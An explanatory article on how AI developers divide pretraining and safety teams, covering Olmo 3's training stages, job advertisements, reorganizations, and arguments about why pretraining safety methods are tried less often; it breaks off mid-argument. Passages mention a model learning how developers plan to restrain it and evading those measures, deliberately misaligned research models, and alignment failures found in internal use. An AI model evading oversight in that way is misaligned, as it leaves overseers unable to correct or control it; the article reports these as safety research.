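# Organizational separation between pretraining teams and safety teams at AI developers

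## Training stages and where safety work can be done

Companies that develop large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, divide the work among teams. One group collects text, decides how much of each kind to use, and runs pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Other groups then turn that model into an assistant, test it, and decide what protections it needs before release. Most safety staff, the employees whose main job is to reduce harm from models, work in these later groups. The people who choose the pretraining data usually work in teams responsible for the model's capabilities. Several proposed safety methods change pretraining itself, so safety staff who do not run pretraining cannot apply them alone.

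### One model from collection to release

Commercial developers disclose little about their training data. In its public summary for GPT-6 Astra under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI gives the amount of audio only as "more than 1 million hours". Olmo 3 is easier to follow because the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released it with its data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage. The largest version has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by commercial standards, so the order of the steps applies to other developers better than the amounts do.

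The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering by length, language and repetition, and blocking spam and adult sites, cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team also filtered a separate crawl of academic PDFs to remove documents that exposed private personal details. Mistakes at this point are easy to fix because the raw files still exist and anyone can run a corrected filter over them. Removing a document's influence is harder once a model has trained on it.

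In the next stage, pretraining, text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, a loss function measures the error, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The team has to choose the network architecture, loss function and data mixture before the run starts. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days, mostly on 1,024 specialist chips, and a developer who wanted a different data mixture afterwards would have to repeat the run.

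Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens of selected web pages, code, machine-written math problems, questions with answers, and worked reasoning. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the term lacks a standard definition. Here it means a shorter stage between the main pretraining run and post-training that uses selected or synthetic documents. For Olmo 3 it took about a day and a half, and undoing it means going back to the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from the end of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues save small but valuable collections for this stage because they would have little effect among trillions of tokens. By the same reasoning, most collections of safety documents would also belong in midtraining.

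The stages so far produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. (Strictly, the base model is the model after pretraining, though Ettinger and colleagues count midtraining as part of building it.) Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Olmo 3's developers first trained it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and successful attempts earn a reward. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the total for post-training at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total. The team has to decide which behavior to reward, but it can revisit that decision in days, and it ran each step several times with different settings.

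Commercial developers are the better guide to evaluation and release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document that accompanies the model) describes testing several snapshots taken during training. The tests for chemical and biological risks also covered a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, to estimate the most the model could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced alignment evaluations for this model that could block even internal use. After evaluation, the developer decides who gets the model and with which safeguards. This decision can be carried out without changing the model itself. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and restricted Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, although the two share the same parameters and differ only in their safeguards. A company can tighten such safeguards at any time unless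 it has published the parameters, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

### The data mixture

Choosing a data mixture means deciding which sources to use, what proportion (or weight) to give each, and what to filter out. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture drew 5.93 trillion tokens from a pool of about 9.3 trillion.

| Source | Share of the pool | Weight in the mixture | Tokens used per token available |
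|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Math web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

A figure above 1 in the last column means that the model was trained on the material more than once. Code got more than four times its natural share, while web pages got less than theirs. The figure for web pages is an average, as the team dropped the lowest-quality pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

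Developers can't find such weights by testing them at full size, because, as *LinMix* (2026) points out, judging even one candidate would take a complete pretraining run. Instead, they train many very small models. Ettinger and colleagues used models of 30 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the final one, and trained each on 3 billion tokens with a different random mixture. Their rule of thumb was five small models for every source or topic compared, so 24 web topics would call for about 120.

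They scored each small model by how well it predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions. For each test, they fitted a formula that predicts the score from the weights, then searched for the weights with the best predicted average. The amount of data available from each source limits this search. If a source has N tokens, the run needs B tokens, and no source may be used more than r times, the source's weight cannot exceed r × N ÷ B. Ettinger and colleagues put r at roughly 4 to 7. For math pages, N is 34.1 billion and B is 5.93 trillion, so the maximum weight is between 2.3% and 4.0%, and the weight they used falls within that range.

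The procedure relies on an assumption stated in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), that a mixture that ranks well among small models should still rank well among large ones. This does not always hold. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best share of knowledge-rich text rose with model size, while the best shares of math and code fell. The list of sources also keeps changing during the work. Olmo 3's PDFs arrived late, so the team froze its existing mixture, treated it as a single source and searched only for the balance between it and the PDFs. *Olmix* (2026), which studies this shortcut, reports that it matched a full recalculation over five changes to the sources while using 74% less compute.

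The choice of tests for the small models strongly affects the resulting data mixture. Olmo 3's tests cover science questions, other multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, math, code, and filling gaps in code, but none of them measures safety. When Ettinger and colleagues swapped in test sets that emphasized question answering, math or code, the procedure returned different mixtures, each better at its own target. A safety test could in principle be included in the average score, but it might not yield useful results with a model of 30 million parameters, since models that small score no better than chance on many ordinary tests.

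### Safety methods by stage

A pretraining intervention is a safety measure that changes the data, objective or design of pretraining. Other safety measures work on an existing model or the system around it. The table's last column is an inference from what each method must change, because developers publish little about who must approve what.

| Stage | Method | What it involves | Must whoever runs pretraining agree? |
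|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Data filtering | Removing documents because of what they could teach the model | Yes |
| Pretraining or midtraining | Alignment pretraining | Adding documents that show AI systems behaving well | Yes for the main run; less clear for midtraining |
| Pretraining | Labels on text | Marking passages as good or bad, or rewriting them with context, so that the model learns the difference | Yes |
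| Pretraining | Changed architecture or loss function | Designing the network, or the way training scores it, so that developers can control its abilities more easily | Yes |
| After pretraining | Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) | Training an existing base model on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text | No, given a copy of the base model |
| Post-training | Preference training | Training the model towards the answers that people or other models judge better | No |
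| Post-training | Refusal training | Training on examples in which an assistant declines harmful requests | No |
| Release | Output classifiers | Running a second model that checks answers and blocks dangerous ones | No |
| Any | Evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or conduct | No for a finished model; early tests need checkpoints from the run |

Developers combine these methods. Some of the models released with *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, were pretrained on filtered data and then given further safeguards in post-training. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the general strategy as defence in depth, in which developers use safeguards at several stages so that the failure of one does less damage.

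Midtraining is hard to classify in the last column. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI chooses the safe course over a harmful one. In one version of the experiment, these documents made up about 1% of the text from the start of pretraining. In others, they were added only during midtraining or in a short extra run after it. Inside a company, different people might have to approve the same kind of documents depending on the stage at which they are added.

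Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) raises a similar problem. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1-8B, a base model, on synthetic documents about a written statement of how the model should behave. Meta had already published the model, so they didn't need agreement from the people who pretrained it. Adding the same step to a company's main model would require time between pretraining and post-training, which the people who schedule the training run presumably control.

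Labels are the least familiar entry. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) mentions two forms from earlier research: control sequences (markers attached to a passage) and paraphrases that put undesirable text in context. Both require someone to process the data before the model is trained on it.

Safety material already has an accepted place in post-training. Tice and colleagues report that Olmo 3's set of 2.15 million example conversations includes about 150,000 on safety. Olmo 3's developer chose its pretraining weights using tests of knowledge, math and code.

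### Four meanings of separation

People who say that safety and pretraining are separate may be talking about reporting lines, which can mislead about what a team works on. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* places a Pretraining Safety team inside the company's Safety Systems organization, apart from the people who train models. The team still works on pretraining, and the advertised duties include designing data curation strategies and adding safety-oriented loss functions to pretraining.

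Decision rights are the recognized authority within an organization to make or veto a given choice. The advertised job is to design, explore and introduce methods, with no stated power to approve or reject a mixture. A safety team could have or lack a veto whether or not it reports to the head of pretraining.

Teams can also be separated by how their success is measured. If a team is judged on average scores in math, code and general knowledge, a filter that lowers the average looks like a loss to that team, even when everyone on it wants a safe model. Moving a safety researcher into the pretraining group would not change this unless someone also changed the tests.

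A lack of expertise or access can also keep safety researchers from working on pretraining. Pretraining requires skill in running thousands of chips together and handling trillions of tokens, and many safety researchers have spent their careers on other problems. They may also lack the data, checkpoints or computing time. Tice and colleagues, who work outside the large developers, had to train their own models of 6.9 billion parameters to study the effect of pretraining data. Security measures can further restrict access within a company. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened control over who could reach them because of the model's hacking ability.

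### Cause or record

The dispute is over whether the separation between pretraining and safety teams affects which safety methods developers try, or only reflects which methods work. On the first view, a promising pretraining method can go untested because its supporters don't control the training run and the team that does has no reason to try it. Companies organized differently should then try different methods. On the other view, safety staff concentrate on post-training and evaluation because their methods work best there. Developers should then adopt a pretraining method if there is good evidence for it, whichever team controls the run.

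Researchers' explanations do not establish whether they chose a training stage for technical or organizational reasons. Tice and colleagues expect developers to adopt a safety technique more readily when it is simple to add and barely reduces capability. OpenAI's researchers studied midtraining because changes there are "easier to derisk" than changes to pretraining and so more likely to be adopted. Changing pretraining puts an expensive run at risk, which is a technical problem but also a reason for the run's owner to refuse the change.

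## What the public record shows about who controls pretraining data

Both views assume that pretraining and safety teams are separate, and job advertisements are the most detailed public evidence on that. An advertisement usually lists a team's duties, the group it belongs to and the other teams it works with. It rarely explains who can overrule whom, and it may omit some duties. Advertisements can therefore show that safety staff work on pretraining, but not that they have no say in it.

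### Anthropic

Anthropic's job advertisements show the clearest division of work. Its ML Performance and Scaling team trains the company's "production pretrained models", according to *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*. Engineers on the team fix hardware faults, shorten each training step, add features such as support for longer inputs, and stay on call during launches. They also work with separate Tokens, Architectures and Systems teams. The Tokens team probably handles the training text, though Anthropic doesn't explain what the team does.

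Anthropic's Pretraining team develops the next generation of models, and its research covers architecture, training algorithms and data processing, according to *Research Engineer, Pre-training*. One sample project is preparing large datasets for "efficient model consumption", which sounds more like getting data to the chips quickly than deciding what the data should contain. Neither advertisement mentions choosing a data mixture or filtering out dangerous material. Judging from their other duties, the pretraining teams are the most likely to choose the mixture.

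Anthropic's alignment teams mostly advertise work on existing models. The Alignment Finetuning team trains models to be more honest, reason better about morality and have good character, according to Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*. It generates synthetic training data, builds evaluations and works with other teams to get its improvements into production models. One of those teams is presumably Post-Training, which Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* describes as taking base models through every step of post-training to produce the Claude models that customers use.

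Alignment researchers at Anthropic seem to need another team's cooperation in post-training as well as in pretraining. This complicates the argument that divided ownership keeps safety methods out of pretraining, because a similar division has not kept them out of post-training. The teams have different goals, however. Anthropic describes post-training as a way to improve capabilities, alignment and safety together, and the methods it lists include Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles. Anthropic tells applicants for the Pretraining team that they will contribute to safe and steerable systems, but the specific duties concern efficiency, scale and model design. A new safety method helps the Post-Training team do its advertised job, whereas a pretraining team might see the same method mainly as a burden.

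The Alignment Science team does more exploratory research. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) lists seven topics:

- supervising models that surpass human ability
- keeping AI systems safe in unfamiliar or hostile situations
- building deliberately misaligned models to study how misalignment arises
- automating alignment research
- assessing models before release
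- defending against attacks and misuse
- the welfare of models

Researchers can do most of this with a finished model or a copy of one. Anthropic lists Interpretability, Fine-Tuning and the Frontier Red Team as examples of groups the team often works with. The list doesn't include Pretraining, but it may not be complete.

Anthropic has tested a pretraining filter for weapons data, so the list of topics does not cover everything its researchers do. Alignment Science's experiments also have some influence on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models become more capable. The team could therefore affect pretraining indirectly, by showing that a model needs a safeguard that only a change to the pretraining data can provide.

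The advertisements also give reason to be careful with the label "capability-focused". Anthropic includes people working to align models with human values among those who would do well on the Pretraining team. All five advertisements end with the same text, which describes the company as "a single cohesive team" working on a few large projects. Standard recruiting language is weak evidence of how people cooperate, but the label is safer as a description of a team's duties than of its members' motives.

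### OpenAI

OpenAI's Pretraining Safety team, part of its Safety Systems organization, is the best evidence against a strict division between pretraining and safety teams. According to an advertisement for the team, OpenAI wants it to find out when unsafe behavior and goals first appear during training, and to assess risks without waiting for a full-scale run. An early warning would let the company change the data before it had used most of its computing budget. The team is also meant to create safer pretraining priors (the behavior a model tends towards because of pretraining, where later training has not covered a situation), and it can use midtraining as well as pretraining to do this. The advertisement has no date and mentions no finished project, so it doesn't show how long the team has existed or whether any released model reflects its work.

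For Pretraining Safety, OpenAI wants people who have developed or scaled pretraining architectures and are comfortable with data pipelines, but it doesn't ask for experience in safety research. For another post in Safety Systems, advertised as *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, it asks for at least four years in AI safety. OpenAI seems to be bringing pretraining specialists into its safety organization, which would help supply the expertise that safety researchers can need to work on the training run.

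OpenAI names Training as a separate group with which its safety teams collaborate, so the Pretraining Safety team, despite its expertise, probably has to persuade Training to adopt what it develops. The wording leaves some doubt, because one of the team's duties is to "introduce" new loss functions into the "pretraining stack", which could mean changing the main run or only building an option that Training may use.

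The Robustness & Safety Training post is similarly ambiguous. The successful applicant will implement new methods in OpenAI's "core model training", which suggests that safety staff can change the main model themselves. But the topics OpenAI lists include reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on attempts to make it misbehave. Developers use both methods mainly in post-training.

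Another change in 2025 moved more work on model conduct into post-training. In an August memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the Model Behavior team would join the larger Post Training team, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. The team of about 14 researchers shaped how OpenAI's models interact with people. TechBriefly (2025) also reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the move to TechCrunch.

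The move shows which stage OpenAI made responsible for its models' personality. It is weak evidence about pretraining because it doesn't establish that the team had any influence over pretraining data before the move or lost it afterwards. OpenAI's separate advertisement for work on personality in post-training lists pretraining data among several useful kinds of experience, so some of the people it hires for that work may know pretraining well.

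Reporting lines changed again in July 2026, when OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. This implies that he thought safety staff had been joining some decisions too late.

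If "model decisions" include the choice of data, which Chen's statement leaves unclear, the change could give the Pretraining Safety team more influence. Glaese's role covers both research and safety teams, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, but it is unclear whether the people who run pretraining report to her. If they do, she would be the obvious person to resolve disagreements between them and the safety teams.

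The public knows little about who makes decisions at OpenAI, even when a major safety decision is public. In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company calls critical. OpenAI has not disclosed who made that decision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

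The position of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. This does not show what those leaders can stop.

Even this description may be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a "messy reorganization" in August 2026. An advertisement that places a team in Safety Systems is good evidence of where the team was when OpenAI wrote it, but weaker evidence of whom it reports to now.

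### Google DeepMind

At least two safety teams at Google DeepMind do work that affects Gemini, the company's main family of models. The AGI Safety and Alignment team, led by Rohin Shah, studies severe risks from systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described two themes for the team: alignment research, such as better ways to supervise models and interpret their inner workings, and the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Shah also listed six results he hoped for by the end of that year, none of which involved pretraining data. They included better monitoring of models' reasoning and a test of debate between AI systems as a method of supervision.

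Members of the team could generally choose their own projects if they could convince Shah that the work would be useful and find enough collaborators. Shah guessed that his views determined about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number made up. He also said that no current project was limited by computing power. By his account, nobody was steering the team away from pretraining, which supports the view that safety staff work on other things because they think those are more useful. But researchers may avoid proposing a project if they expect another team to refuse it, and a list of current projects would not show that.

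In 2025 Google DeepMind told applicants that the team had access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) adds "information about how they were produced". The team may have gained that access in between, or may only have started to mention it. Such information would help researchers study how the data shaped a model's behavior, but it would not give them the right to change the data for the next model.

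Farquhar and Shah also admit that the team's focus on future systems has probably made it late to some opportunities with current ones. Their example is work inspired by the persona selection model, the idea that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining and later training selects among them. If the idea is right, pretraining data affects which characters later training can select. Farquhar and Shah attribute the delay to the team's own research priorities and do not mention a lack of access or another team's refusal.

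Gemini Safety is closer to the production models. In *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, Google advertises for someone to design post-training methods that make Gemini safer and to put them into production. Google argues that output filtering and refusal training were designed for single exchanges and are not enough for agents that plan and act over long periods. The person will work directly with the systems used for post-training and bring in research from the AGI Safety team. Google thus expects safety staff to change the model itself in post-training. The advertisement lists no equivalent duty in pretraining, but a post-training job would be unlikely to include one.

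In December 2025 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, asked Shah whether his team could veto any aspect of training or deploying a future AGI. Shah, speaking for himself, replied that the team's role is advisory and that if Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision stands. Shah also objected to the question, because he thinks safety staff should give decision makers good information and not treat the company as an opponent.

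If Shah thought something was wrong, he would go to his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agreed, she would recommend to the next level of management that the model not be launched. Dragan began as head of safety and now co-leads post-training for Gemini, so a person with a safety background has considerable power over a production stage. An organization chart would show her position but not how much weight she gives to safety. But her power is in post-training, and Shah's example was about a launch. He did not explain how his team would object to a data mixture.

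He told 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of adding more papers and blog posts about AI alignment to pretraining data, so that models would be more useful for alignment research. Now, he said, "we would rather filter out that sort of data". A model trained on text about malicious AI may learn a character that it could later adopt, after poor post-training or in response to a badly chosen prompt. It may also learn in detail how developers plan to restrain it, which would help it evade those measures if it were misaligned.

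Shah was stating a preference and did not claim that Google filters Gemini's data in this way. He raised the subject to explain why he distrusts firm safety commitments, reasoning that a company that had promised to add such documents would now regret it. Still, his remarks show that the head of a safety team has thought about what should go into pretraining. They are also compatible with alignment pretraining, because a developer could remove discussions of how AI might go wrong and still add the kind of documents that Tice and colleagues tested.

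Shah's account of how safety changes reach Gemini suggests why a preference of this kind might not become policy. Gemini is a single model that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed and ability in many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at something else. DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, and Shah advises outside researchers to show that a proposal won't damage the company's other goals. When problems appear after release, his colleagues mostly adjust filters outside the model, because the model is the hardest part to change.

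He also described which kinds of research a company can adopt easily, giving datasets for post-training, metrics, evaluations and monitors as examples. Pretraining data was not among them. Methods that involve many teams are harder to adopt, which he called "organizational complexity". His account gives some support to the view that divided ownership affects which methods developers try, but much of the difficulty he described is technical. Every change needs checking against many other requirements, and that would be true even if one team owned the whole process.

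Shah gave another technical reason for safety staff to concentrate on later training. He thinks a model's tendency to do harm depends on exactly how the developer carries out post-training, and that small changes there could have large effects. Someone who believed this and fully controlled the data mixture would still put safety researchers in post-training.

### Who holds the authority

The claim that capability-focused teams usually hold authority over pretraining data has several parts, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

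| Part of the claim | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams outside safety run pretraining | Documented | Likely, since OpenAI names Training separately | Likely, but only an inference from the duties of the safety teams |
| Safety staff have no part in pretraining | Doubtful, since the company has tested a data filter | False | Unclear |
| Safety staff cannot veto a data mixture | Not stated in the advertisements | Not stated in the advertisements | Supported for Shah's team by his own account |

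The team that runs pretraining has practical control over the data, since a safety researcher needs its help with a filter even after an executive has approved the idea. Engineers busy with a launch can delay a change without formally rejecting it. This kind of control is well documented at Anthropic and likely at the other two companies.

The lack of a safety veto does not establish who has formal authority over pretraining data. Shah's team can't overrule Pichai, but a pretraining team presumably can't either. Senior executives probably approve the largest runs because of their cost and leave most details of the data mixture to specialists. If so, safety staff who failed to convince the pretraining team could still appeal to someone above both groups. Safety staff at Google DeepMind do this in other disputes; Shah wrote in 2025 that his team escalates when bureaucracy blocks something important.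 Staff might be less willing to escalate over the weight of one source in a mixture, especially if the evidence for changing it came only from small models.

Evidence from three companies is also too limited to support the word "usually". Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers train large models too, and they may divide the work differently. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, capability-focused teams probably control pretraining data from day to day, but the evidence does not show that they have the final say.

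A written rule about who approves a data mixture, or a known case of one team overruling another, would be better evidence than any advertisement. Outsiders could obtain both through audits that give independent experts enough access to a company to examine what it does in practice. Shah prefers this kind of audit to public commitments.

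## The case that divided ownership keeps pretraining safety methods from being tried

A pretraining team with day-to-day control of the data could keep a safety method from being tried without refusing it. A safety researcher who doubts the team would agree to a change will probably pick a different project, so no disagreement will be visible.

Few people have made this case in full, and its parts come from people who were mostly discussing other things. Tice and colleagues urge developers to adopt alignment pretraining. Geodesic Research, a nonprofit in Cambridge, England, whose team includes most of the people behind that work, has relayed frontier developers' advice about which changes are easiest to make. Kyle O'Brien, who works there, has described gaps in skill and access. Shah has said that methods involving many teams are harder to adopt. No current or former employee of a large developer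 seems to have said publicly that a pretraining team turned down a particular safety method.

Divided ownership can't be a complete barrier, because Anthropic has tested a filter for weapons data. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a LessWrong post, says the company has also trained models on synthetic documents before using reinforcement learning for alignment. The more defensible claim is that if a method needs the pretraining team's agreement, developers will try it later and less often than an equally promising method that safety staff can apply themselves, and that this gap would shrink if the same people were responsible for both capability and safety. Five mechanisms could produce it.

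### The cost of a failed change

Suppose a new filter removes useful text along with the dangerous text. The pretraining team may find out only after weeks of training, and then have to explain a weaker model or ask for more computing time to start again. If the filter works, the benefit appears months later, when another team finds that the finished model causes fewer problems.

A little algebra separates the technical part of this from the organizational part. Let q be the chance that the change harms the run, C the size of that harm, and B the benefit to the company if the run isn't harmed. On average, the company gains from trying the change when (1 − q) × B > q × C. If the pretraining team gets credit for only a share s of the benefit, the team gains only when (1 − q) × s × B > q × C.

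With invented figures of 10% for q, 50 for C and 10 for B, the company has an expected benefit of 9 and an expected loss of 5, so it should go ahead. A team that gets credit for a fifth of the benefit can expect only 1.8 against the same loss, so it declines. The two sides of the dispute could agree on q and C, which are technical, but they disagree about whether s, the team's share of the credit, is small and whether that matters.

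If this mechanism is real, pretraining teams should become more willing to try safety changes when someone else provides the resources to recover from a failure, for example when an executive sets aside computing time for a repeat run. They should also prefer changes that are easy to undo. Geodesic Research reports advice from frontier developers that midtraining changes are easier to integrate than pretraining changes, which is some evidence for that preference. But a single team that owned everything would also prefer changes that are easy to undo, so the advice is consistent with both explanations.

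Comparing how pretraining teams treat safety methods and capability work would be more informative. These teams take risks with new architectures and new data whenever they expect a better model. If a team accepts a 10% chance of a damaged run to improve math scores but refuses the same chance to improve safety, the size of the risk can't explain the refusal. Nobody outside the companies has the records to make this comparison.

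### What counts as success

A pretraining team can measure its work within hours by loss and benchmark scores. Harm from the finished model is much harder to attribute to its pretraining data. Commercial teams don't publish their rules for scoring data mixtures, but they may well choose them without a safety test, as Olmo 3's developers did.

If this account is right, a safety change that doesn't affect the scores should meet little resistance, but a drop of half a point should be enough to block a change with large safety benefits. The same team should also choose a different mixture if a measure of safety is added to the score.

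Tice and colleagues report that alignment pretraining reduces capability only slightly, so its adoption partly tests whether capability scores are the main obstacle. If they are, developers should have adopted it quickly, at least in the cheaper midtraining form. Geodesic Research says that frontier developers now use these techniques in production and gives Anthropic as its example. That fits the idea that scores matter, but it also suggests that a method with acceptable scores can be adopted fairly soon, so the other mechanisms may be weaker than the argument requires.

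Developers can also give the people who train models a stake in safety. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nick Joseph, who managed more than 40 people as Anthropic's head of training, spoke in favor of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which he thought aligned commercial incentives with safety goals. The reasoning is that a company can't release a more capable model until the required safeguards exist, so the people who want the release have a reason to help build them.

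This is a good reply to the idea that training staff have no reason to care about safety, but a weaker reply to the concern about pretraining methods. A head of training who needs adequate protection by the release date can get it from an output classifier without changing the data mixture. The incentive is to choose the quickest and least disruptive safeguard, which will often be one added late.

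### Experience with large runs

Safety researchers may also propose few pretraining methods because they are unfamiliar with pretraining work. O'Brien says he regularly talks to people who don't know about midtraining, though less often than he used to. He has also been surprised by how many empirical safety researchers leave out replay data when they continue training a model. Replay data is text similar to what the model has already learned from, mixed in with the new material to preserve the model's earlier abilities. Without it, the model often forgets things or writes incoherently. According to O'Brien, using replay data to prevent this is well known among people who work on capabilities.

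A safety researcher with little pretraining experience who trains a model on new documents and sees its general ability fall may conclude that the method weakens the model too much, when the fault was in the training recipe. A pretraining team that hears about the result will be harder to convince next time, even though the method might have worked if someone with more experience had run the training.

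One would expect most safety proposals for pretraining to come from people who have trained models themselves, and more proposals to appear when such people join safety teams. Geodesic Research fits the first expectation because it asks applicants for considerable engineering experience and trains models at a scale that few outside groups attempt. OpenAI's recruitment of pretraining specialists into its safety organization should eventually show whether the number of proposals rises.

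Divided ownership may not be the cause of the problem. People mostly learn to manage large training runs by taking part in them, so a company that keeps safety staff away from the runs also keeps them inexperienced. But many of the researchers O'Brien has in mind probably work outside the large developers and would lack the experience however those companies arranged their teams. He also sympathizes with them, because keeping up with safety research alone is a lot of work. Some of the knowledge is already public, and O'Brien and his team learned about midtraining from the report on Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The gap may therefore be closing without any reorganization.

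### Secrecy and access

Developers treat their training data as a commercial secret. *Let's have more partial insiders*, another LessWrong post, lists access to pretraining data, model weights, reward models and reinforcement learning environments among the things that distinguish a developer's employees from outsiders. An outsider can sometimes get one of these without the others. Someone with only the weights can study refusal training, but can't tell which documents taught the model a dangerous fact.

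Secrecy also makes careful experiments harder. O'Brien points out that it is difficult to match replay data to a model's original training data when the developer hasn't published it, although he thinks researchers can usually assume that it included most of Common Crawl. Geodesic Research says that *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's work on preparing a model before reinforcement learning, lacks the detail others would need to replicate it. Outsiders can then learn that a company has had some success with a method, but not enough to improve on it or find its limits.

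Restrictions on AI tools have recently added another obstacle. O'Brien uses Anthropic's Fable models to help run his experiments, and their safeguards against AI research and development have begun to flag some of his requests. He can still use the models to manage and monitor training runs, but not for ambitious infrastructure work, such as analyzing how chip time is used. He doesn't yet know how much using a weaker model for that work will set him back. The safeguards hinder safety research too, because pretraining research for safety needs much the same engineering as pretraining research for capability.

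If secrecy holds back pretraining methods, outside research should concentrate on models with published data or published base models, and methods that need only a finished checkpoint should be more common than methods that need the original data mixture. Geodesic Research's choices fit this prediction. It now mostly works with Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weights model from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters, and is moving away from full pretraining runs. It says this is because midtraining can be sufficient and because starting from an existing base model lets it study larger, more capable models. The cost of full pretraining runs would favor the same shift even if every developer published its data.

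Most of this evidence concerns barriers between a company and outsiders, but the argument about ownership depends on barriers between teams inside the company. A company can have the first without the second. Google DeepMind offers its AGI Safety team information about how its models were produced, which outsiders don't get. Outsiders can also get some help from developers' staff. Geodesic Research takes advice from Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, and says that frontier researchers have informed its approach without giving it non-public information. It chose to stay independent partly so that it could publish everything, which suggests that its founders expected to publish less as employees.

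### Findings that come too late

Some failures appear only when people use a finished model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several that existing tests had missed, found during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control. It then restored limited access.

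By that point the model's pretraining was long over. Even a company with a single team would have turned first to later training and monitoring, because the findings came too late to change the data the model had been pretrained on. That timing explains why safety work on the current model is concentrated at the end of development, but it doesn't explain why the next model's pretraining data should stay the same.

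Divided ownership could matter in that second step. Someone has to take a failure seen in July, work out whether the pretraining data contributed to it, and persuade the people preparing the next run to change something before they settle the data mixture. The team that found the failure will probably be busy fixing it, and the team preparing the next run may hear about it without learning whether the data contributed. If this happens, a company's incident reports should lead to new tests and monitors far more often than to changes in the next mixture. If safety findings regularly influence the next mixture, the delay is only one model generation.

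OpenAI's list of remedies only weakly supports the pessimistic version. The company was explaining how it made an existing model safe enough to use again, so it had little reason to discuss the data for a future one.

### Expected adoption and missing evidence

These mechanisms could keep a method from being studied even if safety staff can study whatever they like. In a hypothetical example, method A works in post-training, removes 30% of a model's failures and has an 80% chance of being adopted. Method B changes pretraining, removes 50% of failures and has a 20% chance of being adopted.

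| | Failures removed if adopted | Chance of adoption | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (post-training) | 30% | 80% | 24 points |
| Method B (pretraining) | 50% | 20% | 10 points |
| Method B with a more willing owner | 50% | 60% | 30 points |

A sensible safety team studies A, even though B is the better method, because B is less likely to be adopted. If the chance of adopting B rises to 60%, the team should study B instead, even if B's effect on the model stays the same. The break-even point is 48%, where B's expected value is 24 (48% of 50), equal to A's.

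Pretraining teams want good evidence before they risk a run, and that evidence comes from the kind of study the safety team has just decided against. This makes the safety team's decision harder to reverse. Suppose that each year of work on B raises its chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 60%, and that the team can work on only one method a year.

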